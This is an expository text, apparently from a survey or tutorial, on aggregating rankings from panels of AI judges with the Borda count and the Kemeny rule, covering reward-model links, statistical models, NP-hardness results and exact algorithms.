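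Getting the order right can take many judges. With ten items and p = 0.6, about 6 judges put the best item above the worst in roughly 98 percent of cases, but putting two given neighbours in the right order as reliably takes about 480. With p = 0.8, ordering the neighbours takes 36 judges. A panel of five to nine AI judges can therefore separate good answers from bad ones, but it often can't order answers of similar quality. Real panels will do worse, because their judges' errors overlap.

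Colombo and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong inputs by simulating 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversing the true order on some of the tasks. Averaging the scores reversed more than three quarters of the pairs of systems once 2 to 5 tasks were corrupt, depending on how clearly the systems differed. Ranking the systems on each task and combining the rankings by the Borda count reversed that many only once 10 or 11 tasks were corrupt. The comparison puts averaging at somewhat of a disadvantage, because in most settings the corrupt tasks also had larger score differences than the others. But judges do differ in how widely they spread their scores, and ranks remove that difference.

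### Uses with language models

Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RankFusion*, used the Borda count to combine rankings from different sorting algorithms. A language model compared search results two at a time, and Bubblesort and Heapsort turned its answers into rankings of 100 passages. If the model's answers contain cycles, the two algorithms can return different rankings. When two rankings disagree on a pair of passages, a majority vote is tied 1 to 1, but the Borda count can still compare how far apart the passages are in each ranking.

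With the improved prompts, the combined ranking scored between the two original rankings for six of the nine models, and beat both by at most 0.3 points out of 100 for the other three. Combining rankings from different models worked a little better. With Heapsort, a group of three small models scored 71.3, while its best member scored 70.6 and its worst 59.8. The group of medium-sized models also beat its best member, by 0.1 points, but the group of large models scored 74.8, slightly below the 75.0 that GPT-4 scored alone. If it is clear which model is best, using it alone may do just as well.

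Theerthala (2025) used the Borda count in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* to compare eight models that answer questions about personal finance. Two AI judges ranked anonymous answers to 504 questions. DeepSeek-V3 ranked each set five times and Kimi K2 three times, with the answers in a new order each time. Theerthala then averaged the Borda points across judges and repeats. The two judges' rankings agreed with a τ of 0.64, which for eight models means they ordered about 5 of the 28 pairs differently.

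Anyone who copies this design should decide how much weight to give each judge. If all eight rankings count equally, DeepSeek's rankings carry five eighths of the weight. Averaging each judge's runs first gives both judges the same influence.

Potyka and colleagues asked one model the same diagnostic question several times, such as which illnesses could explain a set of symptoms. They merged the ranked replies with Partial Borda, a rule for partial lists, because the replies don't always name the same illnesses. They expected the scores to differ clearly when the model had learned the answer and to be nearly equal when it was guessing, so the scores also serve as a rough measure of confidence. They warn that a model that has learned something false will repeat it, and the false answer will get a high score.

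The choice of rule sometimes makes little difference. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) applied 72 ranking methods, including the Borda count, to 20 models that had attempted each of 120 problems from four maths contests 80 times. On each contest, 19 to 34 of the methods ranked the models in exactly the same order as average accuracy. Versions of the Nanson rule produced some of the largest differences from that order.

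For the Borda count, this agreement follows from arithmetic when answers are simply right or wrong and ties count half. A right answer gets one point for each wrong answer and half a point for each other right answer, while a wrong answer gets half a point for each other wrong answer. With n models, a right answer therefore scores n/2 points more than a wrong one, or 10 points more with 20 models, however many models solve the problem. Ranking the models by Borda score is then the same as ranking them by accuracy. We can learn little from results like these about essays or advice, where there is no answer key and the judges disagree.

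### The link to reward models

The Borda count also turns up in the training of language models, where nobody chose it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give each response a score. The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b depends on their scores u(a) and u(b):

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

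The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent two groups of raters who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when such differences exist but the data don't record them, the learned scores rank the responses by their Borda counts.

When the model fits the data as well as it can, each response's total predicted wins against all opponents equal its actual wins, which are its Borda score. Predicted wins rise with u, so ranking by u must give the same order as ranking by Borda score. Trained on all the comparisons from the five-judge example, such a model would give B the highest reward, although three of the five judges prefer A.

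Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the risk with a chatbot for college applicants. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The few who need the information lose far more than the others gain. A majority vote would make the same mistake, and the Borda count can't infer how strongly anyone cares when there are only two options, with no others ranked between them.

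More options don't always help. In an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), one option comes second on all three queries and has the highest total usefulness, but it gets 3 Borda points and loses to an option with 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone. They also show that the Borda order matches the order of average usefulness if the hidden differences act like random noise of the same kind for every response.

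They tested a real dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They gave the reward models pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful reply higher in 25 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response. When they instead estimated a range of scores for each response and used the low end of that range, the rate fell to 13 percent, with little loss in helpfulness accuracy.

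Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind the theorem to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on chess tournaments. They also note that the match with the Borda count is exact only if the data cover all pairs and the model is free to give every response its own score. Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters, and this restriction can lead a model to score one response below another that every rater considers worse.

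Preparing the data differently can also change the rule. Many developers reduce the raters' answers on each pair to a majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland order instead. In the five-judge example, A wins three majority contests and B wins two, so this step would move the highest reward from B to A.

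## Combining the rankings with the Kemeny rule

The *Kemeny cost* of a ranking is the sum of its Kendall distances to all the judges' rankings, and a *Kemeny ranking* is one with the lowest cost. In the five-judge example, three judges rank A, B, C, D and two rank B, C, D, A. The ranking A, B, C, D is at distance 0 from the first three judges' rankings and 3 from the other two, so its Kemeny cost is 6. The Borda order B, A, C, D is at distance 1 from the first three and 2 from the other two, so its Kemeny cost is 7.

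The pairwise counts give the same result. Each unit of Kendall distance is one judge disagreeing with the ranking on one pair, so we can add up the disagreements pair by pair instead of judge by judge:

Kemeny cost = the sum, over all pairs, of the pairwise count for the lower-ranked item against the higher-ranked one.

The ranking A, B, C, D overrules two judges on each of A's three pairs and none on the other pairs, for a total of 6 again. *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* (Saari and Merlin, 2000) points out that this regrouping saves a lot of work. With six items and ten judges, checking all 720 rankings judge by judge takes over a hundred thousand comparisons.

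Any ranking disagrees with the judges on one side of each pair, so its total number of disagreements is at least the sum of the smaller counts. In the example that sum is 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 6. The ranking A, B, C, D has a total of 6, so it is optimal, and no search is needed to prove it. A ranking's total exceeds this lower bound by the sum of the margins of the majorities it overrules. The Borda order overrules the majority for A over B, which has a margin of 1, so its total is 7.

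This check can also catch errors in published examples. An appendix to *LLMs Judge Themselves* gives B, A, C as the Kemeny ranking of the three lists A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. But A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 2 to 1. The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C, which has 3 pairwise disagreements with the lists, while B, A, C has 4.

If the majorities form a cycle, no ranking can reach the lower bound. Saari and Merlin give an example with 19 voters:

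| Judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, A, C |
| 5 | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 11 to 8, B beats C by 14 to 5, and C beats A by 10 to 9. These majorities form a cycle, so any ranking must overrule at least one of them. If a ranking could follow all three, it would have 22 disagreements with the judges, the sum of the smaller counts. Overruling C over A adds only 1 because that is its margin, so the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, with 23 disagreements. With more items the cycles can overlap, and finding the set of majorities to overrule with the smallest total margin can take a long time.

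### The conditions that single out the rule

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that the Kemeny rule is the only one that meets three conditions. One is neutrality, which Young had also used to single out the Borda count. They allow a rule to return several tied rankings, so the other two conditions are about sets of rankings:

- **Consistency:** if the results of two separate panels have any rankings in common, the combined panel returns exactly those rankings.
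- **Condorcet property:** if a majority prefers A to B, no returned ranking puts B immediately above A. If the judges split equally, A and B can trade places wherever they are neighbours.

The Kemeny rule is consistent because pairwise disagreements are summed over judges, so a ranking with the fewest disagreements for each of two panels also has the fewest for the panels combined. It has the Condorcet property because swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair. If B were immediately above A when most judges preferred A, swapping them would reduce the number of disagreements.

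In a leaderboard with the Condorcet property, at least half the judges prefer each item to the one directly below it. The Borda order in the five-judge example lacks this property because B is directly above A, but three of the five judges prefer A. A Condorcet winner always comes first in a leaderboard with this property, because no item can be directly above it.

Consistency is useful when the rankings come in batches. If the first and second halves of a benchmark each produce the same single Kemeny ranking, the whole benchmark produces that ranking too. This applies only to whole rankings. Young and Levenglick show that with three or more items, no rule that always picks the Condorcet winner can be consistent about winners.

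The eleven-judge panel from the discussion of Young's conditions shows the difference. For the five original judges, the Kemeny rule returns A, B, C, D. The majorities of the six added judges form a cycle, so the rule returns three tied rankings for them: A, C, B, D; C, B, A, D; and B, A, C, D. The two groups' results have no ranking in common, so the consistency condition does not apply to the combined panel, and the rule can return B, A, C, D for all eleven judges. Likewise, if two halves of a benchmark agree on the best system but not on the rest, a different system could win overall.

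*Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) describes a related problem, the no-show paradox, which Hervé Moulin proved in 1988. Under any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, a voter ranking four or more items can sometimes get a better result by not voting. So adding an AI judge to a panel can replace the winner with an item that the new judge ranks lower.

Young and Levenglick proved a stronger result by replacing the Condorcet property with a much weaker condition. It applies only to an item that ties with every other item, and it allows that item to go anywhere in the ranking. Only three neutral and consistent rules meet this condition: the Kemeny rule, its reverse, and the rule that always returns every ranking. Of these, only the Kemeny rule returns the judge's own ranking when there is just one judge.

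If more than half the judges return the same ranking, that ranking is the Kemeny ranking whatever the others return, because it agrees with the majority on every pair. This protects a panel from one erratic judge. In the earlier example with three judges, one judge gave B the Borda win by moving A to the bottom, but the Kemeny ranking stays A, B, C, D. The same property means three models that rank alike can decide the whole ranking on a panel of five.

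Removing items from either end of a Kemeny ranking doesn't change the order of the rest, apart from ties. If the remaining items had an order with fewer pairwise disagreements with the judges, using it in the full ranking would have reduced the total there too. In the five-judge example, removing C and D therefore leaves A ahead of B, but it changes the Borda winner. Removing an item from the middle can change the order of the rest. In the 19-judge example, removing B puts C above A, by 10 judges to 9.

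*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the Kemeny rule for linear reward functions, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features and so can't produce every ranking. Among the rankings such a function can produce, this version chooses the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the judges' rankings. It keeps a form of consistency, but it may rank an answer below one that every judge considers worse.

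### How far the Kemeny rule and the Borda count can disagree

Kemeny left open which of two versions to use. One minimises the total distance to the judges' rankings and is the rule described here. The other minimises the total squared distance. In the five-judge example, the squared distances add up to 18 for A, B, C, D and to 11 for B, A, C, D, the lowest possible total. The second version therefore gives the Borda order, as it does in Young and Levenglick's example. Squaring gives extra weight to the judges furthest from the result, which favours a compromise. Young and Levenglick prefer the first version because the second can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

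Saari and Merlin proved limits on how far the Kemeny and Borda rankings can differ. Each method always ranks the other's winner above the item that the other puts last.

Apart from ties, the first limit can be proved by moving the top item of a Kemeny ranking to the bottom. This reverses all the item's pairs, so the cost changes by the sum of its margins. A Kemeny ranking has the lowest possible cost, so this sum is at least zero and the item's Borda score is at least average. By the same argument, the bottom item's score is at most average.

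With three items and no ties, the two limits together allow the rankings to differ on at most one pair. The 19-judge example reaches this maximum. The Borda scores are 22 for B, 20 for A and 15 for C, so the Borda count swaps the top two items of the Kemeny ranking. On a list of 20 items the limits are much weaker, because they restrict only the ends of the list.

Saari and Merlin nevertheless find it unacceptable that the Kemeny rule treats consistent voters as if they had cyclic preferences, since no voter in Saari and Merlin's model has such preferences. The earlier three-judge cycle, with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, produces the same pairwise counts as two judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, together with one who holds the opposite cycle. As in the eleven-judge panel, a group with these three rankings cancels out under the Borda count but can change the Kemeny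 winner.

The objection is weaker for AI judges that compare two answers at a time, since some of these judges do have cyclic preferences. But if those cycles are mostly errors, it may still be better to let them cancel.

### The likeliest true order

The other argument for the Kemeny rule is statistical. It uses the same simple model as before, in which every judge independently gets each pair right with probability p, and p is above one half. There are m judges and P pairs, so the panel gives mP verdicts. If the true order is r, the number of wrong verdicts is its Kemeny cost, K(r). The probability of the verdicts that the panel gave is then

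p^(mP − K(r)) × (1 − p)^K(r) = p^(mP) × ((1 − p)/p)^K(r).

The first factor on the right is the same for every order. The second gets smaller as K(r) grows, because (1 − p)/p is less than 1. So the order with the lowest Kemeny score K(r) makes the verdicts most likely, and we don't need to know p to find it.

Independent verdicts can form a cycle, though, and we have assumed that every judge returns a proper ranking. The *Mallows model* deals with this by giving probabilities directly to rankings. If the true order is r, a judge returns the ranking s with probability

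φ^d(s, r) / Z,

where d is the Kendall distance, φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting φ = (1 − p)/p gives the same result as the simpler model after throwing out every set of verdicts with a cycle. With four items and p = 0.8, φ is 0.25 and Z is about 2.18, so a judge returns the exact true order 46 percent of the time.

Z doesn't depend on which order is true, so multiplying the probabilities for m judges gives φ^K(r) / Z^m. The most likely order is again the Kemeny ranking.

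The likeliest order can still be quite unlikely. The table applies the model to the five-judge example, assuming that all 24 orders were equally plausible before the judging:

| p | A, B, C, D is the true order | B, A, C, D is the true order | A is the best item | B is the best item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32% | 21% | 42% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 25% | 59% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 19% | 75% | 25% |

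In the first row, the most likely order is A, B, C, D, but B is more likely than A to be the best item. This is because the orders starting with B have a higher total probability than those starting with A, although each one is less likely than A, B, C, D. This happens whenever p is below about 0.64. If the judges are weak and only the winner matters, the first item of the Kemeny ranking can therefore be the wrong choice even when the model is exactly right. In this example, the Borda count would have picked B.

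AI judges can break every assumption in the model. An obviously bad answer is easier to rank than two good ones of similar quality, so p probably differs between pairs. Errors on different pairs aren't independent, because a judge that misreads one answer may misplace it against many others. Different judges may also make the same errors, and questions of taste may have no true order.

The judges' accuracy also varies. On a set of general questions in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, the average τ between a judge's rankings and the human ranking ranged from 0.09 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.29 for a version of GPT-4o. If the human ranking is right, these two judges ordered about 55 and 65 percent of the pairs correctly. The human ranking covers the models' overall quality, not their answers to each question, so the judges may have been more accurate than these figures suggest.

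### Giving better judges more weight

If judge k gets each pair right with its own probability p_k, the same derivation leads to a weighted version of the rule. The likeliest order has the lowest weighted sum of distances to the judges, where judge k has the weight

log(p_k / (1 − p_k)).

This weight is the *log-odds* of a correct verdict. A judge that guesses at random has p_k = 0.5 and a weight of zero. With natural logarithms, a judge with 60 percent accuracy has a weight of 0.41, and one with 80 percent has a weight of 1.39, more than three times as much.

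Suppose the three judges who rank A, B, C, D in the five-judge example are right on 60 percent of pairs, and the other two on 80 percent. The three have a total weight of 1.22 and the two have 2.77. The weighted result is then B, C, D, A, because the two better judges outvote the other three on every pair where they disagree. The accuracies have to be estimated, for example from questions with known answers, and a small error in a very high accuracy changes the weight a lot. Raising an estimate from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the weight from 4.6 to 6.9.

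Confidence can also vary from pair to pair. *Close and Sort* starts from a probability for each pair that one item should precede the other. Overruling the likelier order of a pair then costs the log-odds of that pair. One of its examples has four items; here are its log-odds divided by ten, which doesn't change the best order:

| Likelier order | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C above A | 2.5 | 92% |
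| A above B | 1.5 | 82% |
| A above D | 0.8 | 69% |
| D above C | 0.6 | 65% |
| B above C | 0.5 | 62% |
| B above D | 0.2 | 55% |

The ranking A, B, D, C reverses only the 92 percent row, but its penalty is 2.5. The ranking C, A, B, D reverses two rows, D above C and B above C, and its penalty is only 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. In random examples of the special kind that *Close and Sort* studies, the order that reversed the fewest rows was not the most likely order 15 percent of the time with four items and 64 percent of the time with 32.

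This is only as reliable as the probabilities. A judge that reports 99 percent confidence on pairs where it is right 70 percent of the time gets far too much weight, so anyone using stated confidences should first compare them with the judge's actual accuracy.

### When several rankings tie

A panel can have more than one Kemeny ranking, even with an odd number of judges. For example, the three judges who rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B produce a three-way tie. Each of their rankings goes against one majority and has a total of 4 pairwise disagreements with the judges. Each of the other three possible rankings goes against two majorities and has 5 disagreements. Every item comes first in one of the tied rankings and last in another, so the rankings provide no basis for preferring any item.

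Tied rankings can also agree in part. In Saari and Merlin's example, four of ten voters rank A, B, C; four rank C, A, B; and two rank B, C, A. The rankings A, B, C and C, A, B tie, with 12 pairwise disagreements each. Both put A above B, but C is last in one and first in the other.

If every group were a hundred times as large, one voter out of a thousand could move C from one end of the Kemeny ranking to the other by switching groups, while the Borda scores would barely change. Saari and Merlin consider this instability a drawback of the Kemeny rule.

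Near-ties can affect longer lists in the same way. George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, studied pairwise tables built from a sample of the voters' answers. They proved that a small error in the table can raise the cost of the resulting ranking only slightly. But the ranking itself can be completely reversed, even if the sample is missing just one voter's answer on each pair. This happens when the judges are almost equally split. Very different rankings then have nearly the same cost, so a low cost doesn't show that the order is reliable.

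When several rankings tie for the lowest Kemeny score, a report should list them all if there are few, and otherwise give at least their number and the pairs they all order the same way. For the ten voters, that would be "A above B, with the place of C undecided". Giving the lowest score and the score of the next-best ranking also helps show how close other rankings came.

If a system needs a single order, its designers should choose the tie-breaking rule before anyone sees the results. Many programs return the first optimal ranking they find, which may depend on the input order of the items. Choosing at random among the tied rankings avoids this. Any money for more judging is best spent on the pairs that the tied rankings order differently.

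### Partial rankings

With complete rankings, the Kemeny ranking also has the highest average Kendall's τ to the judges. Each judge's τ is 1 − 2d/P, so the average over m judges is 1 − 2K/(mP), which rises as the Kemeny cost K falls.

The two can come apart when a judge leaves items out. An appendix to *LLMs Judge Themselves* gives an example with six judges and six items, in which judge 5 ranks only four of them:

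| Judge | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, F, D, A, E |
| 2 | B, A, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | C, A, B, D, E, F |
| 4 | C, B, A, D, E, F |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 6 | C, A, B, D, F, E |

The method that the appendix calls Kendall–Tau aggregation needs complete rankings, so it drops judge 5. Of the other five judges, three prefer B to A, and the result is C, B, A, D, E, F. The Kemeny rule can keep judge 5, with fewer votes in the pairwise table for pairs that include E or F. According to the appendix, the result is then C, A, B, D, E, F because judge 5 changes the majority between A and B.

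Judge 5 only brings A and B to a 3–3 tie. The rankings C, A, B, D, E, F and C, B, A, D, E, F both have the lowest possible Kemeny score, 12, so both are Kemeny rankings, and the appendix reports only one of them. The example still shows that dropping a judge can hide a tie.

Another way to average τ is to compute it for each judge over only the pairs that judge ranked. Judge 5 ranked 6 pairs and the others ranked 15 each, so each of judge 5's pairs counts two and a half times as much. This breaks the tie between A and B and makes C, A, B, D, E, F the only winning ranking. The extra weight seems hard to justify, because judge 5's opinion on A and B counts for more only because it left out E and F.

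Filling the pairwise table involves a similar choice, between shares and counts. George and Dimitrakakis use the share of voters who prefer each item, among those who compared the two. With shares, a pair that one judge compared can count as much as a pair on which ten judges all agreed. Counts give the second pair ten times the weight, which fits the statistical model, since every verdict is a separate piece of evidence. With complete rankings, shares and counts give the same result.

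## Computing the exact Kemeny ranking

Of the n! possible rankings of n items, the Kemeny rule picks the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the judges' rankings. Four items have 24 rankings, which we can check by hand, but 100 items have more rankings than there are atoms in the observable universe. The difficult part is choosing which majorities to overrule when they form cycles. The number of rankings alone doesn't make the problem hard, because sorting numbers also picks one order out of n! and takes almost no time.

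### What the hardness results mean

A method runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

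John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that it is still NP-hard with only four judges, and with every larger even number. Proofs for odd panels took longer because an odd number of judges can't tie on a pair, so every pair has an arrow in the majority graph, which leaves less freedom in constructing a proof. A proof for seven judges came in 2019. It also covers every larger odd number, because adding two judges with exactly opposite rankings to a panel doesn't change the result. The cases of three and five judges, which are common sizes for a panel of AI judges, remained open.

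*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) settled both cases in July 2026. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, working alone, found a proof for five judges in almost seven hours and later one for three judges in about four. Peters then simplified the proof with the help of AI models and formalised it in the proof-checking language Lean. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) independently proved the three-judge result and showed that the problem stays hard even if the judges split 2 to 1 on every pair. The problem is easy only for panels of one or two judges, where any judge's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

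Peters's proof starts from the known hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible cross between them. Each point becomes six groups of items, with cycles arranged so that exactly two orders of the groups minimize disagreement with the judges' rankings. One order stands for the left side and the other for the right. Each link becomes two more items, which add less disagreement when the link's ends are on different sides. A fast method for Kemeny rankings would therefore also find the best division.

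The groups in this construction are so large that the smallest network the proof allows with at least one link, which has seven points, turns into about 172 million items. A smaller construction may well exist, but the theorem is about how the work grows as lists get longer. Eight items still aren't hard to rank exactly, because they have only 40,320 possible rankings, however the judges rank them.

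Longer lists can also be easy to rank exactly if the judges agree enough. Madarasi uses a classical result that there are no cycles if every majority is larger than two thirds. In a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A, each judge can agree with at most two of the three majorities. With m judges, the three pairwise counts therefore add up to at most 2m, so they can't all be above 2m/3. When every majority is larger than two thirds, the order they give is the only Kemeny ranking. With five judges, this condition holds if at least four agree on every pair.

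### Short lists

The number of judges has little effect on the computation. Once the pairwise table is complete, the computation needed to check a ranking depends only on the number of items (Romano, Coraggio and colleagues, 2026, *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*).

The simplest exact method is to try every ranking. This works for eight items and even for ten, which have 3.6 million rankings, but fifteen items have 1.3 trillion.

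*Dynamic programming* avoids most of this work by solving small groups of items first and reusing the answers. If x comes last in a group, the other items should be in their own cheapest order, because x adds the same cost whatever that order is. Write N(x, y) for the pairwise count of x against y, and best(S) for the lowest cost of ordering the items in group S. Then

best(S) = the minimum, over every item x in S, of best(S without x) + the sum of N(x, y) over the other items y in S.

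The added sum counts the judges who are overruled when x goes below everything else in the group. In the five-judge example, where three judges rank A, B, C, D and two rank B, C, D, A, a single item costs nothing and the larger groups work out as follows:

| Group | Cost for each choice of last item | Cheapest order |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A: 3, B: 2 | A, B |
| A, C | A: 3, C: 2 | A, C |
| A, D | A: 3, D: 2 | A, D |
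| B, C | B: 5, C: 0 | B, C |
| B, D | B: 5, D: 0 | B, D |
| C, D | C: 5, D: 0 | C, D |
| A, B, C | A: 0 + 6 = 6, B: 2 + 7 = 9, C: 2 + 2 = 4 | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | A: 0 + 6 = 6, B: 2 + 7 = 9, D: 2 + 2 = 4 | A, B, D |
| A, C, D | A: 0 + 6 = 6, C: 2 + 7 = 9, D: 2 + 2 = 4 | A, C, D |
| B, C, D | B: 0 + 10 = 10, C: 0 + 5 = 5, D: 0 + 0 = 0 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | A: 0 + 9 = 9, B: 4 + 12 = 16, C: 4 + 7 = 11, D: 4 + 2 = 6 | A, B, C, D |

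The last row gives the same Kemeny ranking and cost as before. The amounts added in that row are the Borda scores (9, 12, 7 and 2), because putting an item last overrules each judge once for every item that judge ranked below it. If two choices of last item tie, keeping both lets us list every Kemeny ranking at the end.

The method computes n × 2^(n − 1) sums. For four items that is 32, which is more than the 24 possible rankings, but the number of sums grows much more slowly than the number of rankings. Ten items need 5,120 sums, and twenty need about 10.5 million, compared with 2.4 billion billion rankings.

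In single-threaded timings from November 2026, *Close and Sort* measured 57 microseconds for 6 items and 0.442 seconds for 18. Each further item slightly more than doubles the time, so 25 items should take a little over a minute and 30 items most of an hour. Memory also becomes a problem, because 30 items form more than a billion groups. Methods that discard partial rankings which cannot lead to the best full ranking can do better. Bredereck's *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2009) found exact rankings for real examples with up to 30 items.

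For a typical panel, these times are tiny compared with the judging. If five judges compare eight answers in pairs, in both orders, they make 280 model calls. At two seconds per call, the judging takes over nine minutes if the calls run one at a time, and at least two seconds if they all run at once. By the timings above, dynamic programming then takes about 0.3 milliseconds. In a training run with a thousand such sets of answers, the exact rankings would take about a third of a second in total, so there is little reason to use an approximation for lists this short.

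### Integer programming

For longer lists the usual method is *integer programming*, which describes the problem with variables that must be whole numbers and leaves the search to a general solver. For every two items a and b, the variable x(a, b) is 1 if a ranks above b and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises

the sum, over all pairs, of x(a, b) × N(b, a) + x(b, a) × N(a, b),

subject to

- x(a, b) + x(b, a) = 1 for every pair
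- x(a, b) + x(b, c) + x(c, a) ≥ 1 for every three items, in both directions round the triangle.

The sum is the Kemeny cost. The first condition makes the solver choose one order for each pair. The second, called a *triangle constraint*, rules out cycles. For the three judges whose majorities put A over B, B over C and C over A, following every majority would make x(B, A), x(C, B) and x(A, C) all 0. But one of the triangle constraints requires these three to add up to at least 1, so the solver has to go against at least one majority. Ruling out cycles of three items is enough, because when every pair has an order, any longer cycle includes three items that form a cycle themselves.

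Solvers usually begin by letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. The optimal solution to this easier problem gives a lower bound on the Kemeny score. If all its values are whole numbers, it is a Kemeny ranking. Otherwise the solver fixes a variable at 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and drops any branch whose lower bound is no lower than the score of the best ranking found so far.

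The number of triangle constraints grows from 112 for eight items to 323,400 for 100. Phung and Hamel (2025) warn in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* that solving times become very long and unpredictable from about 100 items if the solver gets no extra help.

Size isn't the only thing that matters. Fagiolo, Baioletti and Santucci (2026), in *Linear Ordering Problem*, list the standard test cases for the same problem with arbitrary tables of numbers, and how many of them have a proven optimum:

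| Type of table | Items | Proven optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Trade between industries | 44–79 | 50 of 50 |
| Random numbers | 40–50 | 71 of 90 |
| Random numbers, some replaced by zeros | 100–250 | 30 of 30 |
| Larger tables made from the trade data | 150–250 | 0 of 78 |
| Counts from random rankings | 100–200 | 0 of 75 |

The last row is the closest to a panel of judges, but its judges rank at random. Judges who agree about most pairs produce fewer cycles, which makes the exact ranking much easier to compute.

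An order proven optimal may not be the only optimal one. Fagiolo and colleagues cite work showing that all 50 industry tables had more than one optimal order, and 21 had over 500,000.

### Splitting the list into blocks

Before searching, we can check whether the list splits into smaller ones. If every item in an upper block beats every item in a lower block by majority, and the two blocks together contain all the items, then every Kemeny ranking puts the whole upper block first. Otherwise some item from the lower block would sit directly above one from the upper block, which the Condorcet property rules out. This rule is the *extended Condorcet criterion*. We can apply it repeatedly, solve each block separately and join the results.

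If eight items split into two blocks of four, each block has 24 possible rankings, so there are 48 to check instead of 40,320. In the five-judge example, every item forms its own block, so no search is needed.

With an odd panel, sorting the items by the number of majority contests they win makes the blocks easy to find. The first k of the n items have k(k − 1)/2 contests among themselves and k(n − k) against the rest. They form an upper block exactly when their wins add up to k(k − 1)/2 + k(n − k), because they have then won every contest against the rest. In the five-judge example, A has 3 wins and B has 2. Their total of 5 is the most that two items out of four can have, so there is a split after B.

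One surprising pairwise result can merge many blocks. If the bottom item beats the top item, the items may not split into blocks, even though the order of most pairs seems obvious. A panel can cause this by misjudging a single pair.

A very large majority can fix the order of two items without any blocks. Phung and Hamel (2024), in *Optimal Majority Rules and Quantitative Condorcet Properties of Setwise Kemeny Voting Schemes*, proved that with n items, if more than 1 − 1/n of the judges place A above B, every Kemeny ranking does too. For eight items the threshold is seven eighths, so eight judges out of nine are enough, but a panel of five would have to be unanimous for the result to apply.

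### Fixing pairs in advance

A smaller majority can also settle a pair if the other items don't get in the way. The 2025 paper by Phung and Hamel gives a test for this. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but some Kemeny ranking has y above x with a few items between them. There are two obvious ways to repair it:

- Move x up until it is just above y. This saves the margin of x over y, but it may overrule majorities that prefer the items in between to x.
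- Move y down until it is just below x. This saves the same margin, but it may overrule majorities that prefer y to the items in between.

If at least one repair always lowers the cost, no Kemeny ranking can have y above x. Checking every possible group of items in between would take too long, so the test uses a weighted average of the two repairs. When the average lowers the cost, at least one of the repairs must do so as well. Write δ(a, b) for the margin of a over b. The pair is settled if some weight w between 0 and 1 gives

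δ(x, y) > the sum, over every item z that could lie between them, of max(0, w × δ(y, z) + (1 − w) × δ(z, x)).

An older test from 2020 always used w = 1/2. In the five-judge example, A's margin over B is 1, and C and D could lie between them. B beats C and D by 5 each, and C and D each have a margin of −1 over A. With equal weights, C and D each contribute (5 − 1)/2 = 2, so the sum is 4 and the test fails. With w = 0, the sum is 0 and the test succeeds, because all the weight is on moving A up, which can only help when A beats everything it passes.

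Each settled pair reduces the number of items that could lie between other pairs, so we repeat the test until it settles no more pairs. The settled pairs can also split blocks that majorities alone can't. Phung and Hamel give an example with four judges and eight items, where the majorities separate only the last item. The older test settles 13 of the 28 pairs and the new one settles 24. The other four pairs have no single correct order, because the panel has eight Kemeny rankings that order them differently. If we need only one of these rankings, an extended version of the test settles those four pairs too.

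The share of settled pairs can be a misleading measure of progress. Phung and Hamel simulated ten judges ranking 500 items, using the Mallows model to control how noisy the judges were. When each judge ordered two neighbouring items correctly 53 percent of the time, the researchers' full set of tests settled 98.9 percent of pairs and reduced the largest block from 484 items to 100. At 51 percent, the tests still settled 95.0 percent of pairs, but the largest block had 496 items. The items in most settled pairs were probably far apart in the true order, and the unsettled 5 percent of pairs were enough to keep nearly the whole list in one block.

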